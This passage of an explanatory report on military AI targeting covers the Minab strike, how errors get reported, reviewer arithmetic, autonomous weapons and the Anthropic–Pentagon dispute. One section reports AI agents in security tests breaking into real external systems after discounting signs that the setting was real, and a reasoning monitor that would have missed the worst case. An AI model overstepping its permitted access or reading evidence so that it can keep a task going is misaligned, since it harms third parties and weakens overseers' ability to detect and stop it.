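Senators have also concentrated on who decides. Mark Kelly added a provision to the defense bill meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). That autumn, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress) still urged Congress to put stronger safeguards in the bill. Human authority matters for other reasons, but it would have done little to reveal the error at Minab, where by all accounts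 a person approved the strike.

### Other armed forces

Britain's military has treated errors that kill its own personnel differently from errors that kill civilians in air strikes. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave drew on Reason's ideas about safety culture, and in 2010 the government created a Military Aviation Authority to regulate flight safety separately from the commands that fly the aircraft. Yet Britain has acknowledged only one civilian death from years of air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

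Access explains part of the contrast, because investigators can examine their own wreckage more easily than a bombed street in Syria. But crews and their families also belong to the organisation or have influence over it, unlike people in Raqqa.

In 2019, after Dutch journalists had investigated, the Netherlands acknowledged that its 2015 strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, had killed about 70 civilians. That took more than four years. Israel published findings and dismissed two officers within four days of its drones killing seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza on 1 April 2024. Most of the victims were foreigners, and their governments and the well-known charity demanded answers. These cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that armed forces can investigate quickly when people they can't ignore demand answers. No comparable armed force seems to publish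 reports of errors by its targeting software.

### What a useful report would contain

The public AI Incident Database lists the Minab strike, but the entry, *Incident 1492*, rests on only two press articles, which shows how little information outsiders have. An automatic classifier marked AI as the main cause and filed the case under "lack of capability or robustness". The evidence so far points instead to an outdated record, so a developer who relied on the entry might fix the wrong problem.

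A report from inside the military could be short and far more informative. The analyst in the water truck case might write: "Model 7.3 labelled a water truck a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.91. The drone video was eight minutes old and was taken in light snow. One analyst had accepted the label. I had 40 seconds and saw a hose. No commander had seen the request."

The model number and the video let developers repeat the error and check whether a new version fixes it. The high score and the snow suggest the software may be overconfident in winter, which other units can test. The first analyst's acceptance shows that a human check also failed, and the 40 seconds may explain why. The last sentence indicates how close the error came to causing a strike. The report names nobody. A report on an error like Minab's would also need to include the date when someone last confirmed what the building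 was, and any warning the user had seen.

Analysts should not have to write a report for every rock the software marks as a truck. The system can log rejected detections automatically, and analysts can write reports only for errors that got past at least one human check. If a first reviewer rejects 98% of 1,000 false detections, 20 remain, and a second reviewer would report any he or she catches.

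Even a good reporting scheme will miss most errors. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, often because they did not think an event was reportable. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of safety, since a rise can mean more errors or more honest reporting.

To estimate how often the system is wrong, an independent team would have to recheck a random sample of approved targets with fresh sources. If the team checked 300 and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. Rechecking would take skilled staff away from other work, but the estimate would include errors that nobody had noticed. Israeli intelligence staff reportedly checked such a sample from Lavender's list, but the army then relaxed its checks.

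## Which lessons carry over to more autonomous systems, and which do not?

Most weaknesses of today's advisory systems would do more harm in a weapon that acts alone, because no reviewer would catch its errors, unless its software made far fewer of them. If software proposes 1,000 strikes and 5% are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets ten bad strikes through. With no reviewer, all 50 go ahead. Other weaknesses would shrink or move to a different person. The record of today's systems also doesn't show how software that pursues a goal over many steps might fail.

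### What the reviewer contributes

The figures below are invented, and all assume 1,000 decisions with 50 errors.

| Who checks | Share of errors caught | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A careful reviewer | 80% | 10 |
| A hurried reviewer | 40% | 30 |
| A supervisor who sees a quarter of the decisions in time and catches 80% of the errors among them | 20% | 40 |
| A reviewer who relies on the same bad data as the software | 0% | 50 |
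| Nobody | 0% | 50 |

The supervisor in the third row oversees weapons that attack unless somebody stops them. This person is as good at spotting errors as the careful reviewer but can't veto an attack that is over before they look at it. If *N* is the number of decisions, *e* the error rate, *s* the share of decisions the supervisor sees in time and *c* the share of errors they catch among those, the number of wrong strikes is *Ne*(1 − *sc*).

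By the same arithmetic, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5% to 1% before an army could remove the careful reviewer without causing more errors, and to 3% before it could remove the hurried one. Removing the reviewer with the bad data would add no errors, because that person prevents none. An army that has let its checks shrink to 20 seconds would lose little protection by removing the reviewer, though it could also lengthen the checks again.

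Reviewers also reject correct proposals. If the careful reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 950 correct ones, the army gives up about 48 valid strikes to prevent 40 wrong ones. That trade is easy to accept when the targets are suspected junior militants asleep at home, but terrible when they are incoming missiles.

### Changed conditions and old data

The lesson about distribution shift carries over almost completely. A detector on board a weapon would encounter the same snow, jungle and camouflage netting that caused errors in Maven's, but nobody would be checking its detections. Wood and Rebera take their example of software that flags an unarmed person as a threat and imagine it in an autonomous weapon. The weapon's users don't know which mistakes the software is prone to, so they can't set limits that would prevent those mistakes. If the weapon is beyond radio range, nobody can call it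 off either.

Commanders can still limit where and for how long a weapon searches, which reduces the number of things it could wrongly attack. Makers can also train its software on more images. The software in the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 frames, over five times as many as Maven's first training sets contained. Wood and colleagues note that these frames would make a film of less than ten hours, and doubt that this is enough for a weapon. But playing time is a poor measure, because 800,000 photographs from many places would train a detector far better than ten hours of film from one road. A buyer would need to know how many landscapes, seasons and types of camouflage the frames cover.

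Old data affects some autonomous weapons more than others. A missile sent to the coordinates of the Minab school would have hit it whether or not an officer had approved the launch. A drone that searches for its own targets uses current images, and its camera might have shown children playing in the yard. This would have helped only if developers had built the software to recognise signs of civilian use and break off the attack. Such a drone would also rely on some old data, such as a no-strike list loaded before launch and training images of vehicles as they looked last year.

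### More attacks per operator

In a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission, three to six people work to get one small attack drone to its target, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. They include a pilot, someone who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. CSIS thinks only software can reduce this staffing burden.

Suppose a unit has 60 people and needs six people to fly each drone, so it can fly ten at once. If software let each person supervise ten drones, the unit could fly 600. If 5% of attacks went wrong, the expected number of errors per wave would rise from 0.5 to 30. To keep that number at 0.5, the error rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

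More attacks also destroy more real targets, so a commander might accept the extra errors, particularly against an armoured column with no civilians nearby. The supply of weapons limits the number of attacks too. In Gaza, the army reportedly ended its mass strikes on junior militants to save bombs. But small drones are cheap, and Ukraine already uses hundreds of thousands a month, so a shortage of weapons would restrain an army less than it once did.

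### Trust moves to whoever activates the weapon

With an autonomous weapon, no officer is asked to approve recommendations, so none can approve a wrong one too readily. For this reason, Wood and colleagues think such weapons raise fewer problems of people handing a decision to a machine than target recommenders do. But someone still has to activate the weapon, and that one judgement covers every attack it then makes.

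A commander may have hours to study test results before activating a weapon, whereas a reviewer may have seconds. But the commander decides before anyone knows what the weapon will find. A long run of successes may also make the commander less careful, just as the US Army became less careful because of the Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War.

Supervision may be harder with more autonomous systems. Several manufacturers are developing drones that fly as wingmen to a piloted jet. Wood and colleagues expect the demands on the pilot to grow with the number and sophistication of the drones, until others begin to see the pilot as a bottleneck. That would create pressure to leave fewer decisions to the pilot.

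In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst Arquilla (2026) argues that people who approve strikes already defer to the software. He says roughly 500 targets were hit each day in the first weeks of the war with Iran, and divides 24 hours by that number to get just under three minutes per target. This calculation assumes that one person examined every target, so it doesn't show that people defer to the software, though he may be right that they do.

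### Fewer near misses to learn from

An analyst who rejects a wrong label can report it as a near miss, but in an autonomous weapon the same wrong label leads to an attack. Removing the analyst therefore also removes the easiest source of evidence about the software's weaknesses. The first sign of a problem may then be a death, and the unit responsible may never hear about it.

Software can log every detection and, unlike people, has no career incentive to hide mistakes. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would require autonomous weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such logs would be an improvement on the al-Qaim case, in which US Central Command could not tell whether AI had been involved.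 But a drone that explodes on its target destroys its log unless it has already transmitted it. And a log entry such as "launcher, 0.91" records only what the software detected, so someone still has to find out whether the object was a launcher.

### Why accidents may be normal

Advisory and autonomous systems may not be clearly separate, so lessons from one may apply to the other. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it does so without an operator. If an army removed the approval step from its targeting software, the detectors and databases would still have the same faults. That scenario does not describe the Maven Smart System, which CSIS notes was built for intelligence and targeting, not for directing thousands of drones.

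In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason to expect trouble. He argued that in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small faults will sometimes combine into a disaster however careful everyone is. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that events follow each other so fast, and with so little slack, that people can't step in. Perrow called such accidents normal because they result from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

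The Patriot's shootdown of the F/A-18 in 2003 fits this description well. The false missile track, the automatic mode and the order to ready the launchers might each not have been fatal on its own. Even the standby rule, a safety measure, helped turn an order to prepare into an order to fire. An officer who has to approve each shot provides slack, so removing that officer couples the system more tightly.

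Perrow's theory is hard to test because it does not predict how often accidents should happen. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, found that some organisations run complex, fast-moving systems with very few accidents. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small errors. This is a good reply to Perrow, but it offers limited reassurance about military AI, because armed forces do not seem to have a comparable habit of reporting AI errors.

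Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applied similar reasoning to these weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He asked how much damage a faulty weapon could do before a person corrected it. If a weapon makes ten attacks a minute and its operator needs five minutes to notice a fault and stop it, it could make 50 wrong attacks. If a person has to approve each attack and one comes up every ten minutes, the same delay allows at most one wrong attack.

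Scharre also pointed out that copies of a weapon share the same flaws, whereas people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, split into 20 missions of 50 each. If 5% of attacks go wrong independently, there are about 50 errors in total, or two or three per mission on average. If a flaw appears in only one mission but spoils every attack in it, there are still 50 errors, but they all happen on one day and perhaps in one town. A person approving each attack would probably notice the problem after the first few errors. Even a weapon that errs less often than people do could therefore make more errors on its worst day.

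### Why a lesson may not carry over

Wood and colleagues object to treating all these systems as one technology. They argue that the main concerns with a weapon that only completes the last stretch of an attack are reliability and predictability, while a system that recommends targets can also distort its users' judgement.

An error rate measured on the Patriot missile defence system would not help predict the error rate of Lavender, the Israeli program that scored people in Gaza, or vice versa. The Patriot looks for objects whose speed and path few civilian objects share. It has seconds to respond, and people may die if it does nothing. Lavender used data such as phone use to estimate whether someone belonged to an armed group, a category the officers themselves defined in different ways. The Patriot failed on aircraft whose identification signals didn't work, while Lavender's errors included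 cases where militants had given their phones to relatives. Neither kind of error has a counterpart in the other system.

The general causes of failure carry over to more autonomous systems better than error rates do. One such cause is defining the target too broadly before any operator uses the system. The Patriot's classification criteria were too broad for the missiles Iraq was likely to have, and Lavender's training data reportedly used too broad a definition of a militant.

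Another objection is that people are also unreliable, but evidence that software outperforms a person does not show that it outperforms a person who checks its output. Suppose that tired analysts working alone get 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and software working alone gets 30 wrong. If a rested reviewer catches 80% of the software's errors, the two together get only six wrong.

When there is no time for a human check, the comparison with the tired analyst is the right one. US F-16 fighters have software that takes over and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, for instance after the pilot blacks out. Waiting for approval would defeat the purpose. The software can measure height and terrain directly, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. Missile defence is similarly urgent, but a wrong shot can kill a friendly crew. Deciding whether a man in a van is a fighter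 is very different, because no sensor measures whether he is one and an error can't be undone.

### What a recognition model cannot warn of

A detector's task ends once it has drawn a box on an image and labelled it, whereas an AI agent works towards a given goal over many steps, using the result of each to choose the next. Wood and colleagues use the term "full mission autonomy" for weapons that would make and carry out their own plan of attack. The German firm Helsing has already tested software called Centaur, which flew a Gripen E fighter in practice combat against a piloted fighter while a person on board supervised.

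Agents can fail in ways that detectors can't. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models, working as agents in security tests, broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that they tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, in ways that favoured continuing the task. Its pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe.

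The agents' errors leaned towards finishing the job, whereas a detector's error in mislabelling a truck doesn't depend on whether the label would help a mission succeed. An agent ordered to destroy a headquarters might similarly explain away signs that the building is now a school. Checking may also be harder. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which looked for reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because it would have concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real. A reviewer has much the same problem when checking a target against the record that contains the error.

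These four incidents occurred in unusual tests with the normal safeguards switched off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated repeat of the worst case, newer models took harmful actions much less often, though still at rates that concerned the company. No public report describes a military agent behaving like this.

Good behaviour in a narrow system, such as a detector that labels a million images correctly, is no evidence of how an agent would respond to signs that its orders rest on a mistake. An army can use Maven's record to learn what its agents might fail to see, but it would have to test the agents themselves to learn how they act on the information they have.

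### Where Ukrainian drone makers draw the line

The Ukrainian companies that spoke to Livingstone have a person give the final command to strike, both for moral reasons and because automatic targeting often fails on camouflaged vehicles. But Russian jamming gives them a reason to automate more, because a drone that loses its radio link can't receive a command. One manufacturer, TAF Drones, therefore sells a "Last Mile module" that guides the drone to its target even after the link is lost, according to Wood and colleagues.

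The two practices are compatible if an operator picks the target while the link still works and software then handles the approach. But once the link fails, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

How close other countries have come to full autonomy depends on the definition. CSIS writes that nobody has yet fielded a drone with complete onboard autonomy and that Russia has come closest with its V2U, but later in the same paper says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security notes that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the categories. This makes it hard to evaluate any claim that a country has or has not fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

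### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. The 2012 version treated a weapon as autonomous if it could select and attack targets by itself once activated. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it also listed possible causes of failure, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, lost communications, coding errors and cyberattacks. The Pentagon thus recognised years before Maven that human involvement could cause failures.

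The directive requires that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition. It doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and an official quoted by Breaking Defense said that the 2023 version prohibits no particular weapon. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt, according to Army Recognition. The 2023 rewrite added ethical principles, a flowchart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs review, and a working group.

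It is hard to tell how much the review restrains anyone. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that in March 2019, more than six years after the directive first took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the review. In August 2023 an official said the process had begun but the details were classified. In the years without a review, the services may have been building nothing that needed one, the exemptions may have covered what they built, or the prospect of a review may have discouraged them from proposing weapons that would need it.

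On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

The Senate committee's draft would write the review process into law and make the "human judgment" standard more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and switch to manual control. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to make sure that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, for example by using camouflage and decoys, yet the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it otherwise largely supports the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urges the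 department to make the most of them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that led the Pentagon to exclude Claude was partly about fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop these limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and the company refused a day before the deadline.

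In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave reliability as the main reason for the limit on weapons. He wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", that they could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve reliability.

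The government's main reason was that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to use their tools within the law. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company", Fox News reported. Under Secretary Emil Michael added that Anthropic could change the model's guardrails and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

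Each side has a point that the other doesn't answer. A commander can't base plans on software that might refuse a lawful order halfway through an operation, even if the supplier's motives are good. But a weapon can be unreliable even when its use is lawful and the customer has the authority to order it. Bot Mutiny's summary of Michael's reasons includes no claim that frontier models could safely select and attack targets alone, and neither side published error rates for such a use. Amodei's judgement dates from February 2026 and models have improved since, but Anthropic's own assessment in September gives little reason to think the question is settled.

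The courts ruled on the government's powers, not on the technology. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a broader law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform functions the department considered necessary, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

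Other suppliers now have less room to set such limits. The June memorandum also bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). A supplier that comes to believe its model is unsafe in a weapon will have to persuade the Pentagon to stop using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).
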